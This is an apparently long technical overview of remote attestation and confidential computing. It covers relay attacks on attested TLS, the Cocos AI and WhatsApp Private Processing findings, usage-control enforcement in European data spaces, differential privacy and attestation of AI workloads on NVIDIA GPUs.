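Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, found the same weakness in a computer that its user can touch. Suppose Alice wants to check that her PC is free of malware before she types a password. She connects a small trusted device, which sends a nonce and checks the TPM's quote. Malware on the PC forwards the nonce to the attacker's computer, which has a genuine TPM and runs approved software. That computer returns a valid quote, so Alice types her password and the malware copies it. Parno called this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

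Parno wrote the situation down as logical rules and derived a contradiction. Alice vouches that nobody has tampered with her PC's hardware. The PC claims to contain a certain TPM, T. By the rules, T is then in a secure computer, so Alice can trust both T and the PC. But T is really in the attacker's computer, which is not secure, so she can trust neither. The faulty rule is:

If computer C claims to contain TPM T, then T is in C.

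To repair it, a trusted person has to vouch for T's location, or Alice needs a direct hardware connection to the TPM.

Disconnecting the PC from the network does not help, because the attacker can extract T's key in advance and build it into the malware. Alice's device can't detect the relay by timing the reply either, because a TPM of the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. Parno thought a special port leading directly to the TPM would be safest, but that manufacturers were unlikely to add one soon. The more practical option was to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case.

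The hospital cannot read a label in the company's building, so it needs someone to vouch for the chip, as the lists and endorsements that followed the physical attacks of 2024 and 2025 do. *Proof of Cloud* also compares the registers in a virtual machine's evidence with those of the data centre's TPM. This is meant to catch an operator who combines evidence from two different machines.

### How attested TLS works

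In TLS (Transport Layer Security), the successor to SSL, the client and server agree on a key by a method called Diffie-Hellman. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server picks y and sends gʸ. Each can then compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly do. For example, let g be 2 and take remainders after division by 23. If x is 3 and y is 4, the two sides send 8 and 16, and both calculate 2, the remainder of 8⁴ and of 16³.

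In simplified form, the opening exchange of TLS 1.3, called the handshake, goes like this:

1. **ClientHello:** The client sends a random number and gˣ.
2. **ServerHello:** The server sends its own random number and gʸ. Both sides encrypt what follows.
3. **Certificate:** The server sends its public key.
4. **CertificateVerify:** The server signs a hash of the messages so far with the matching private key.
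5. **Finished:** Each side confirms that it saw the same messages.

Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this exchange. The protected program ties the evidence to a key or a connection by putting data of its choice in a free field before the chip signs. Designs differ in when the chip signs:

```
Before:  chip signs -> hellos -> certificate with evidence -> hospital sends key
During:  hellos -> chip signs -> certificate with evidence -> hospital sends key
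After:   hellos -> certificate -> finished -> chip signs -> evidence -> hospital sends key
```

| Time of signing | What the program ties the evidence to | What has to change | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | The server's public key | How servers obtain certificates | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | A value from the opening messages, often with the server's public key | TLS itself | Diversion and relay |
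| After the handshake | A value that both sides derive from the completed connection | Neither TLS nor certificates | None |

The last two columns follow Sardar's *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (2026). All three versions also need changes to the software that uses the connection.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) puts SGX evidence in the certificate before the handshake, so that existing TLS software needs no changes. The client can also check everything locally, without contacting Intel for each connection, but the evidence can be as old as the certificate.

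In a relay attack, such as the cuckoo attack, the attacker passes on evidence from a genuine protected machine. In a diversion attack, the attacker sends the hospital's connection to a machine other than the one it requested, such as one whose protection the attacker has broken. A hospital that checks only what software is running can't tell the two machines apart, so it should also require an ordinary certificate for the company's server.

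Evidence signed after the handshake can resist relays if it is tied to the exporter, a value that both ends of a TLS connection can derive from the finished handshake. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different exporters, so evidence tied to one doesn't match the other. The connection is already open when the hospital checks the evidence, so the hospital has to hold back its key until it has finished checking.

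### Testing the bindings with ProVerif

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif to analyse evidence signed during the handshake. ProVerif searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. It treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, but a researcher can give the attacker a particular key to see what attacks that makes possible.

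Suppose the client accepts evidence e on a connection with secret a, and the server produced e on a connection with secret b. The evidence is tied to the connection if a always equals b. The researchers tested this for three secrets:

- **G1:** the shared value gˣʸ
- **G2:** the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages
- **G3:** the key that encrypts the client's data

They proved that any design meeting G3 also meets G2, and any design meeting G2 also meets G1. The hospital needs G3 because that key protects whatever the hospital sends.

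They tried seven ways to tie evidence to a connection:

| Value in the evidence | Designs that used it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The client's random number from TLS | WhatsApp's Private Processing, before a revision | An attacker can forward it to a genuine machine |
| A separate nonce for attestation | None named | An attacker can forward it to a genuine machine |
| The early exporter, derived from the ClientHello | None named | It contains nothing from the server |
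| The server's public key | None named | It fails if the private key leaks |
| The nonce and the early exporter | None named | They contain nothing from the server |
| The nonce and the public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project and Meta's revised design | It fails if the private key leaks |
| The nonce, the public key and the early exporter | An earlier IETF draft | It fails if the private key leaks |

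Sardar (2026) reported in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that all seven methods failed to meet even G1, and so met none of the three goals. The researchers proposed adding a cryptographic value to the CertificateVerify message, which would meet G2. They believe no design can meet G3 during the handshake alone without breaking other properties of TLS.

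### The leaked key and Cocos AI's reply

The vulnerability database entry CVE-2026-33697, published in March 2026, covers the flaw in Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on their combined data in confidential virtual machines. It has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In *TLS and TEEs* by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, Cocos AI's developers explain their design. For each connection, the client sends a 64-byte nonce. The protected machine creates a new key pair, fills the free field with

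SHA3-512(public key | nonce)

and puts the signed evidence in its certificate.

An attacker between a client and a protected machine can forward the client's nonce to the machine and receive a certificate with valid attestation evidence. The attack works only if the attacker also has the certificate's private key. With that key, the attacker can sign a separate handshake with the client, who then sends secrets to the attacker.

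Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding. They wrote that the design's security depended entirely on the key staying inside the protected machine, and they planned to adopt the proposed change to CertificateVerify. They added that an attacker would have to break the machine's memory isolation and intercept the network connection, and that using a new key for each connection limits the time available for an attack. Sakurai similarly argues that relaying against such designs requires a physical attack.

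But an attacker who can predict a key does not need to extract it during the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point out that software inside the virtual machine generates the key, and that a copied virtual machine or a faulty source of random numbers can make it predictable. Some AMD processors, for example, sometimes returned poor random numbers while reporting success.

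Sardar and colleagues also compare the score of 7.5 with BadRAM's 5.3 and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence, because WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores, and the relay depends on a leak that attacks like these might cause.

The finding prompted changes. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Consortium project archived it, and the designers of an IETF draft withdrew their draft, which had the same flaw. In September Privasys, another affected supplier, switched to attestation after the handshake. Cocos AI disclosed two more flaws in August, both with a score of 9.1. One let Cocos AI's software accept AMD evidence with an empty free field, so the evidence was not tied to any connection.

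### The dispute in the IETF

By autumn 2026, the IETF's SEAT working group (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) had competing drafts but no agreed standard. According to Sardar, it is the first IETF group whose charter requires formal analysis.

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, still want to attest during the handshake. Their August draft ties the evidence to

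b = F( H(ClientHello | ServerHello), H(server's public key) ),

where F is a standard function for deriving one value from others. Each side puts new random data in its hello message, so b is different for every connection. An attacker in the middle has to substitute a different gʸ to be able to read the data, which changes b. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that this resists relays as well as an exporter does. They assume that the server's private key never leaves the protected machine and that the TLS software is correct. In some designs the TLS software runs outside the protected part, and a dishonest host could ask the protected part to sign any value of b. The protected part therefore has to check that the public key in b is its own.

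Sardar and colleagues reject the design because b contains no secret that only the two ends share. They also argue that long connections need attestation after the handshake anyway, so attesting during it as well only adds complexity. Their table of seven methods does not include a hash of both hello messages, so its results alone do not settle the question. Sheffer and colleagues agree that their design still needs formal validation. Sardar also co-wrote the main draft for attestation after the handshake, so he is not a neutral judge.

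Another participant, Nathanael Ritz, used the published models to build new ones of the Cocos AI flaw and a proposed fix. Ritz reported that the flaw remains when a quantum-resistant method replaces Diffie-Hellman. Sardar and colleagues also list Ritz's own draft as vulnerable.

Some work outside the drafts leaves the TLS software unchanged. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a system in which an observer inside the virtual machine watches for the gʸ that the local TLS software sends, and the evidence is tied to that value. The client compares it with the gʸ it received. The kernel and the TLS software keep y secret, so the hospital has to approve them too.

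A relay can also deceive a protected service that asks for evidence about a client, when a compromised client forwards the request to a clean computer. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses this by requiring evidence from the same machine and program that opened the connection.

### What reviewers found in WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could offer AI features, such as summaries of encrypted chats, without letting Meta read the chats. Before the launch, it hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the service. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reports the results. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and working machines. They assumed that Meta employees might attack the system. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data during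 processing, but reported 28 issues, eight of high severity.

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, by Trail of Bits, reports that the system's attestation evidence contained no nonce or timestamp. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have saved its evidence and TLS keys, then used them to run a fake server anywhere. TLS normally limits the damage from a stolen session key to one session, but without a nonce the attacker could have kept presenting the same evidence indefinitely. A review by NCC Group (2025) also found a missing freshness check.

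Meta's fix was to put the client's random number from TLS in every report. Sardar and colleagues later broke this method, among others, because an attacker can forward the number to a genuine machine. Trail of Bits had recommended a value derived from the whole handshake. Sardar points out that the reviewers used no formal methods, which may be why they missed the relay attack. In September 2026 Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's revised design as vulnerable.

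WhatsApp also relied on the patch level that the firmware itself reported, so an attacker with old, broken firmware could claim to have the latest patches, as with AMD's first version of SEV. The app now takes the version from AMD's certificate for the signing key and rejects any version below a minimum.

The reviewers also found two inputs that the measurement did not cover:

- **Settings files.** The virtual machine loaded these after the measurement. A Meta employee could have used one to make the system load malicious code, while the evidence stayed valid. Meta now allows only safe characters and blocks dangerous settings.
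- **Hardware tables.** The hypervisor gives the virtual machine a list of its devices. A false entry could have given a fake device access to protected memory. Meta now uses a boot loader that checks the tables.

The other high-severity findings included WhatsApp's failure to tie attestation evidence to Meta's own machines and the language-model servers' failure to check their GPUs' attestation. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four before the launch. It chose to leave the other eight, all of low or informational severity. The consultants did not test physical attacks.

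### What the hospital should require

The hospital should send a new nonce for each connection and reject evidence that doesn't include it. In the passport model, the hospital accepts a verifier's signed result instead of the evidence. That result stays usable until it expires, so the hospital should require a short lifetime.

The hospital should also require evidence tied to the completed connection, calculate the expected value itself, and hold back the decryption key until the value in the evidence matches. This connects the evidence to the machine at the other end but does not show whose machine it is, so the hospital still needs the server's certificate and a list of chips in places it trusts.

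A study that lasts for months needs repeated checks, which let the hospital apply new rules, such as a higher minimum firmware version after somebody finds a flaw. TLS 1.3 has no built-in way for a server to authenticate itself again after the handshake, so the simplest solution is to reconnect. Sheffer and colleagues suggest opening the new connection before closing the old one to avoid a gap. Designs that attest after the handshake can instead repeat the exchange on the same connection.

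Finally, the hospital should know which software the company might present to it. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry without detection. For WhatsApp, Meta records the hash of each approved image in a log run by Cloudflare, and the app rejects any machine whose measurement is not in the log. Meta could still approve a malicious image, but the image's hash would be public, and researchers could ask what it was for. This matters particularly because Meta also writes the app that does the checking.

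The log is useful only if outsiders can examine what its entries refer to. Hess and colleagues found three flaws that would have stopped researchers from listing every image that handled user data, and Meta fixed them. Outsiders still could not rebuild the images from public source code, so they had to analyse the finished files. The reviewers advised Meta to publish as much source code as possible and to set a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. For the hospital, a log that covers only one program would be easier to check and would show whether the company had ever approved a second version.

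## Sharing data under enforceable terms, 2016 to 2026

Fresh evidence tied to the connection lets the hospital check which program on which machine will receive its records. The hospital and the company also need terms that their software can read and apply. Two partners can agree on these terms by hand, but a car maker can't do that with thousands of suppliers. Since about 2016, companies and research institutes in Europe have been building data spaces, which are networks whose members find each other's data, negotiate terms and exchange data directly instead of through one large platform.

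### International Data Spaces

The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) publishes a reference architecture for such networks. Each member runs a connector, a gateway that sends and receives data and handles the contracts. The data provider makes an offer, the data consumer makes a request, and the two reach an agreement after any negotiation. They write the agreement in a language based on the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard for usage rules. The designers of Trusted Virtual Domains listed a common policy language as an open problem in 2005.

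IDSA's *IDS Usage Control Contract* lists 21 classes of rule that members can combine, including limits on purpose, location and number of uses, and a duty to delete the data. One example lets a consumer use data only for defect analysis and only until 30 December 2022.

The consumer's connector is supposed to apply the agreement. IDSA's *IDS-RAM 4* divides the work of a reference monitor among several components. Suppose a supplier allows use only in the EU and wants a record of each use:

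1. The enforcement point stops the data on their way to an application and asks for a decision.
2. The decision point consults the agreement and sees that it needs the connector's location.
3. The information point looks up the location, for example in the network's information service on its members.
4. If the connector is in the EU, the enforcement point releases the data. The execution point reports the use to a clearing house, which keeps the log.

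How many rules work this way depends on the software. The connector in IDSA's *IDS Usage Control Policies* implemented nine of the 21 classes, including these:

| Rule | What the connector does |
|---|---|
| Use within a period, or at most n times | Refuses access outside the limit |
| Use only by a named connector, or one with a given security level | Checks the connector's identity or security profile |
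| Delete by a date | Refuses later access and runs a scheduled deletion |
| Log each use or notify someone | Sends a message, but grants access even if the message fails |
| Use only for one purpose, in one place or by people in one role | No check |

A consumer could also exceed the limit of n uses if its connector automatically negotiated a new contract, so the documentation recommends turning off automatic negotiation.

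Other software covers more restrictions. The German research organisation Fraunhofer states in *MY DATA Control Technologies* that its engine supports every restriction that members can define in International Data Spaces. But an engine can apply a rule about purpose only if a program that the consumer runs reports the purpose truthfully.

Catena-X, the car industry's data space, relies on contract law to limit what data may be used for. Its connectors use the digital credential each member receives on joining to check that a company has signed the network's framework agreement. The consumer only has to consent to the rule on purpose, according to *Policies in Catena-X* from Eclipse Tractus-X, the open-source project behind the network's software. Catena-X's *Data Exchange Governance* (2025) obliges the consumer to use the data only for the agreed purposes. Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies And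 Contract Definition* acknowledges that usage policies currently rest on legal agreements and not on technical enforcement. IDSA project manager Turkmayali (2023) likewise wrote in *Data usage control* that some rules need organisational management.

Since the consumer could modify its own connector, IDSA also runs a certification scheme. IDSA's *4.2.4 Component Certification* sets three assurance levels, from a self-assessment to an outside audit of the source code. Three separate trust levels describe what a connector can do, and only the highest adds protection against internal attacks. At that level, under *4.1.3 Securing the Platform*, no single administrator may directly control any layer of the system. IDSA suggests TPMs and trusted execution environments (TEEs) as ways to prove what a connector is running, but warns that current TEE products do not attest the whole software stack.

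### A platform that keeps the data in enclaves

In 2024, Lohmöller, Matzutt and colleagues argued in *Complementing Organizational Security in Data Ecosystems with Technical Guarantees* that certification and staff training cannot stop insiders. Every company that receives data has an insider's access and may profit from breaking the rules. The researchers assumed that members of a data ecosystem would cheat if nobody outside could notice, and moved enforcement into enclaves.

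Their platform has a data owner and a data user, who wants an analysis of the owner's data. Each can have a company act for it in the data space. A central key enclave holds the owners' policies and keys. The user's side runs a policy enclave, which checks the terms, and a processing enclave, which runs the analysis. An exchange works as follows:

1. The owner's side attests the key enclave and gives it the policy and the decryption key. It uploads the encrypted data to ordinary storage and can then go offline.
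2. The user requests the data. The key enclave checks that the policy allows this user and attests the user's policy enclave.
3. The key enclave sends the policy and the key to the policy enclave.
4. The policy enclave checks the remaining terms, such as the date and the number of earlier uses. It then starts a processing enclave with a program that the policy allows.
5. The processing enclave fetches and decrypts the data, runs the program and gives the user only the result.

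The key binds the policy to the data. Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but the key enclave releases the key only with the policy, and only to code that will apply it.

This also makes deletion enforceable. Readable data exist only inside enclaves, so approved code that makes no copies can erase the last readable copy. The guarantee fails if the enclave's code or hardware has a flaw, but the key enclave can refuse machines with known vulnerabilities.

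To enforce a rule such as "use n times", the policy enclave stores a sealed count of uses on the user's disk. Lohmöller and colleagues say the user cannot reset this count. But sealing alone does not stop a rollback attack, in which the user restores an older copy of the count, and the paper describes no hardware counter or remote service that would prevent one.

The researchers tested the platform by clustering gene sequences from a public competition, in data sets of 0.3 to 6 megabytes. The whole exchange took about 50 times as long as it did without protection. The two attestations took only 138 milliseconds. Nearly all the other added time was spent moving data in and out of the enclave, because an SGX enclave must leave its protected mode for every disk access. Lohmöller and colleagues expect TEEs that protect a whole operating system to avoid this. VC3's much lower overhead in 2015,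 although partly simulated, also suggests that the slowdown comes largely from the prototype.

### Different hardware and shared ledgers

The prototype used only Intel processors, but companies in a data space buy their own computers and seldom choose the same kind. In his dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), *Trustworthy Distributed Usage Control Enforcement in Heterogeneous Trusted Computing Environments*, Wagner (2024) developed a protocol that lets machines with TPMs, Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone attest to one another. He also built a trusted start-up process for small devices that use TrustZone, which divides an Arm processor into a normal and a secure part.

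Attestation in Wagner's system is transitive, as it is on Lohmöller's platform. Each component checks the next, so the owner does not have to check them all. If anyone tampers with a component, the system withdraws the usage rights.

Hardware that uses a common protocol can still differ in how much protection it provides. A TPM, unlike SGX, does not hide a server's memory from the operator. Wagner therefore calculates a score for how well the system, in its current state, can enforce a given policy, and a dashboard shows the score to the data owner.

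Other designs replace the central service with a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly alter. In *Blockchain based Resource Governance for Decentralized Web Environments* (2023), a diver called Bob shares photographs of a rare whale with a biologist called Alice. His rules allow only research applications in Europe to open a photograph, a set number of times and for a set number of days. A program on the blockchain keeps a reliable record of the rules, but enforcement depends on an SGX enclave on Alice's computer, which stores the photograph and applies the rules. Bob can ask the blockchain program to collect the usage logs from every enclave that holds his photograph.

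In this design, the enclave stops protecting the photograph once the checks succeed and it passes the photograph to ordinary software, which hands it to the research application. If Alice copies the photograph there, her copy remains after the enclave deletes its own. The enclave also looks for expired photographs only when outside software calls it, so Alice could delay the deletion by blocking that call. Lohmöller's platform avoids the copying problem because it runs the analysis in an enclave and releases only the result.

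### Data with several owners

Several hospitals may want to train a cancer classifier on their combined records. In *Styx*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing TEEs do not suit this case because manufacturers designed them for outsourcing, where one customer owns the data and the program and distrusts only the host. Attestation gives each hospital the hash of the training program, but each must review the program to know what the hash represents. This is impractical if an outside company wrote the program and keeps its code secret. Attestation also does not settle who may use the trained model, which derives from every hospital's records.

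Their system, Styx, encrypts each data set together with its policy. Inside the TEE, a layer of trusted software runs the training program in a sandbox that gives it no file or network access of its own. The trusted layer releases the data to the program only after checking all the data sets' policies together. It also checks each output against those policies, then encrypts it with a new policy attached, so the model stays under the hospitals' joint control. The hospitals have to review the trusted layer, which contains no company's secrets, but in principle they don't have to review the training program.

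Checking the data sets together makes new kinds of rule possible. Suppose hospital A allows its records to make up at most 20% of the training data, and hospital C requires its own to make up more than half. If A, B and C contribute 100, 100 and 300 records, their shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, and training can start. If C contributes only 150, A's share rises to 29% and C's falls to 43%, so the system blocks training.

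Zhao and colleagues tested Styx with a small public data set on breast cancer, simulating three hospitals on one SGX server. Attesting the software and fetching a key took about 135 milliseconds on first contact with another hospital's key service. Policy checks on the input and output took about 2 milliseconds each. Programs in the sandbox ran at a little under half their normal speed on a standard benchmark. When the heavy calculations ran in a trusted library outside the sandbox, the average slowdown was 3%, but the hospitals must also trust the library.

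Styx does not yet extend its policies to GPUs, which limits its use for training large models. Data owners must also still review programs. In the example policy, each hospital lists the hashes of the training programs it approves, because otherwise a malicious program could hide patients' records in the model it is allowed to produce. Zhao and colleagues' threat model excludes covert channels, such as signalling data through the processor's workload.

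### Limits on purpose and place

All of these TEE designs express a permitted purpose as a list of approved programs. Bob's photograph opens in research applications, while a policy on Lohmöller's platform can name the exact algorithm. As with the hospital's limit to one study, the contract has to cover what people do with an approved program. If Alice opened the photograph for an advertiser, the usage log would show only that she had used an approved application.

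Location is easier to test because it is a physical fact, but most designs trust the location the recipient reports. In the blockchain design, the enclave gets the computer's position from software outside it, which Alice could change to report Ireland wherever she is. *D-GATE* (Meyer zum Felde, Reding and Lux, 2023) measures signal delays instead. The enclave exchanges messages with reference machines that the data's owner selects, and releases results only if it has a recent location report. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the enclave within 150 kilometres of the reference machine. The operator can delay the messages, but this only enlarges the area where the enclave could be.

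In a test from Paris, the round trip to Madrid took 18.5 milliseconds, which proves only that the two machines are within 2,775 kilometres of each other. The true distance is 1,052 kilometres. The round trip to a neighbouring data centre took 0.668 milliseconds, which proves only that it is within 100 kilometres. With many reference machines, Meyer zum Felde and colleagues consider the method precise enough to identify an average-sized country but not a city or a building. The reference machines also report the time, so the enclave can enforce an end date without trusting the operator's clock.

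The method assumes that nobody can extract attestation keys, but researchers extracted them in TEE.fail. An operator with a stolen key could run a fake enclave near the reference machines while processing the data on another continent.

### What the answers reveal

A user of Lohmöller's platform could submit a program that outputs its input. Attestation would confirm that this program ran in a genuine enclave, but the user would still get all the data. The owner therefore has to approve the program or rely on a trusted party that audits and signs programs.

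Even a program that works as intended can leak private data through its answers. In the earlier HIV example, the counts 41 and 40 together revealed one man's diagnosis. Attestation identifies the program, but what its answers reveal depends on the data and on what the user already knows. Zhao and colleagues treat leakage through repeated queries as something to control, since it may be impossible to eliminate.

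Output review checks each result before release. On Lohmöller's platform, a policy can require the user to show the result to the owner, or let the owner decide whether the user receives it. A reviewer can notice a table that lists patients by name, but will probably miss two counts requested weeks apart that look harmless separately. The owner also has to stay available, and learns what the user is investigating. Laputa (2025), which Zhao and colleagues describe, instead restricts the queries, accepting only those in a special form that software can check against a policy.

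Differential privacy limits the leak mathematically by adding random noise to the answers. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's record. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε = 0.1, any answer is at most about 10.5% more likely with the man's record than without it. For a count, the noise would typically be around 10 patients in either direction. The hospital's program might then return 47 and 36 instead of 41 and 40, and someone comparing them would learn very little about the man.

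The protection weakens with each query because the values of ε add up. A thousand queries at 0.1 each give a total of 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. If the hospital wants a total of 1, each of its 1,000 queries can have only 0.001, and the typical error grows to 1,000 patients. Tighter methods of calculating the total allow less noise, but still too much for a count of 41 to be useful. The hospital would have to allow far fewer queries or accept only questions about large groups. With ten queries, the typical error in each answer would be about 10 patients.

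Lohmöller and colleagues suggest that a platform could require such a method before it releases results. Attestation would then show that the approved noise-adding program had run. The program would still need a record of the ε already used that the company cannot reset. It would also need random numbers that the company cannot predict, since the company could otherwise subtract the noise.

### Pilots and production

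IDSA's *The Data Spaces Radar Version 4* sorts data spaces into five stages: exploratory, preparatory, implementation, operational and scaling. A data space counts as operational once its first use case is in operation.

*Why many data space initiatives face a financing gap* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that many initiatives stall after the pilot and that over 85% struggle to find stable long-term funding. TNO says the reason is often money, not technology. Its successful examples include Edu-V, which shares digital learning materials and had nine years of public investment, and Zorgeloos Vastgoed, a property network that large trade associations finance. TNO attributes their success to funding, governance and value to members, and does not mention technical enforcement of usage rules. The EU's Data Spaces Support Centre, now in its second phase, also concentrates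 on making such projects financially viable, according to Fraunhofer ISST's *data spaces support centre* page.

The enclave designs are at an earlier stage. Wagner evaluated his system in an example manufacturing scenario, and the blockchain design ran on a local test network. Lohmöller and colleagues expected only minor technical difficulties in connecting their enclaves to an existing data space connector, but did not build the connection.

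## Attested AI workloads on graphics processors, 2022 to 2026

Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations in parallel. Enclaves and confidential virtual machines protected only the main processor and its memory. A hospital that wanted a large language model to read its records therefore had to choose between protection and speed. NVIDIA, the main maker of GPUs for AI, began to extend this protection to GPUs with its H100 chip in 2022.

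### Three parties who distrust each other

Suppose a developer sells a language model that summarises patient records. The hospital wants to use it, and the analysis company runs it on its own server. The records and the model now have different owners. The model's value lies mostly in its weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes what each party fears:

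- The developer fears that the company will copy the weights.
- The company fears that the developer's program will attack the company's other systems.
- The hospital fears that the company will read the records during processing, and that the developer will misuse or leak them.

The company can protect itself with ordinary isolation, by running the developer's program in a separate small virtual machine. The other two need protection from the company, which controls the server.

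A confidential virtual machine is not enough to protect an AI workload on a GPU, because other devices cannot read its private memory. A disk or network card can store or carry data that the virtual machine has already encrypted, but a GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs an unencrypted copy in its own memory. On an ordinary server, administrators of the host can freely read and change that memory, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains.

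### NVIDIA's confidential mode

The H100 was the first GPU with a full confidential mode. NVIDIA had earlier tried to adapt its previous generation of GPUs, but that design could hide only data, not code, and could not detect changes to either. NVIDIA opened the H100's confidential mode for early access in July 2023 and later made it generally available for virtual machines with a single GPU. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

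NVIDIA has published few details of the design. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced it together from drivers, patents and their own experiments.

NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU during manufacturing and certifies the matching public key. Only a security processor on the chip can use the private key. At start-up, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then derives a second key from a secret in the chip and measurements of the firmware, and uses that key to sign attestation reports. A GPU with different firmware therefore gets a different signing key.

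NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. From this secret they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The driver encrypts data and puts it in memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. Results return the same way. A counter on each channel lets the GPU detect and reject replayed data.

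Data in the GPU's memory stay unencrypted, but a firewall blocks the host's access. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte area through which a host controls an NVIDIA H100. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the area's 4 million positions returned values. With it on, only 1,042 did, and NVIDIA has not documented what they do. The H100's memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't insert a circuit board between the two, as is possible with a server's memory modules. Gu and colleagues thought opening the package would probably destroy the chip.

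A verifier sends the GPU a nonce and gets back a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component or setting. The verifier checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root key and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches NVIDIA's signed list of reference values for those versions, and compares them with the hashes in the report.

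Gu and colleagues also found leaks. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying information readable, so the host can follow the progress of commands. The host might also reorder, repeat or drop some commands by changing that information. The time large transfers take can reveal their size. These leaks expose activity but not the records themselves. The researchers could not assess the path that carries most AI calculations, because NVIDIA keeps the software for it closed.

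### Composite attestation

A GPU's attestation report shows that the chip is genuine and runs known firmware, but not what software controls it. Intel (2026) therefore warns that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment. It recommends composite attestation, which evaluates evidence from the CPU and the GPUs together and gives a single result.

In Intel's service, software in the virtual machine collects a quote from the processor and a report from each GPU, up to eight per request. Intel checks the quote, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's verification service and returns a signed token with both results. For each GPU, the token lists the model, whether debugging is off, whether the nonce matches and whether the certificates are still valid. It also includes a single yes-or-no result for all the GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel can instead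 check the GPU reports itself, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, points out that the GPU's report covers the firmware but not the driver that loads it. A doctored driver could undermine the encrypted session, so the virtual machine's own measurements have to cover the driver. If an attacker can forge the processor's evidence for those measurements, as in TEE.fail, they no longer show that the driver is genuine.

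### One key release from start to finish

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how a server obtains the key to an encrypted model. In the hospital's case, it would work as follows:

1. **The developer packages the model.** It signs the program that will run the model, encrypts the weights and writes a policy on when its key server may release the key. The company receives a file it cannot read. The hospital learns the program's hash and can insist on an audit before accepting it.
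2. **The reference values go on file.** The company and the supplier of the confidential software register the expected measurements of the virtual machine, the program and the GPUs. The developer and the hospital can now see what an approved system looks like. They should check the list, because a false entry would let a doctored system pass.
3. **The company starts the virtual machine.** The processor measures it. The company knows which server it is on but cannot read its memory. The others have learned nothing new.
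4. **The virtual machine asks for the key.** The key server answers with a nonce. The developer learns that someone wants to run its model.
5. **The virtual machine collects evidence.** This covers the processor, the GPUs, the program and the rules under which it runs. The company can block the messages but cannot alter the evidence without breaking the signatures.
6. **The verifier judges the evidence.** It rejects an old nonce, unexpected firmware, disabled security features, revoked certificates or a GPU in the wrong state. If everything passes, the developer knows that its own program is running on protected hardware. It still knows nothing about the patients.
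7. **The key server releases the key.** The key travels over an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine. The company sees that a reply arrived but not what it contained.
8. **The program loads the model.** It decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPUs over the encrypted path. The company learns only how long this takes.
9. **The hospital sends its first request.** Its software demands evidence of its own, with a new nonce and tied to the connection, and compares the program's hash with the one it approved. It then sends a patient's record and receives the summary. The company learns the time and size of the messages. The developer learns nothing, unless its program sends something back.

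NVIDIA's sequence ends when the service opens for approved traffic. The hospital's check in step 9 is an addition, needed because the key server protects the developer and applies the developer's policy, which may not cover what happens to the records.

If the company switches off the GPU's confidential mode to read its memory, verification fails in step 6 and the company is left with an encrypted file. If it instead starts a modified virtual machine that copies every request, the measurement from step 3 does not match.

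NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that the arrangement does not protect against. Besides familiar ones such as bugs, side channels and physical attacks, these include a malicious program from the developer, data that the program writes to its own logs, and a dishonest administrator of the verifier or key server. The hospital therefore also has to control where the program can send data and what it may log.

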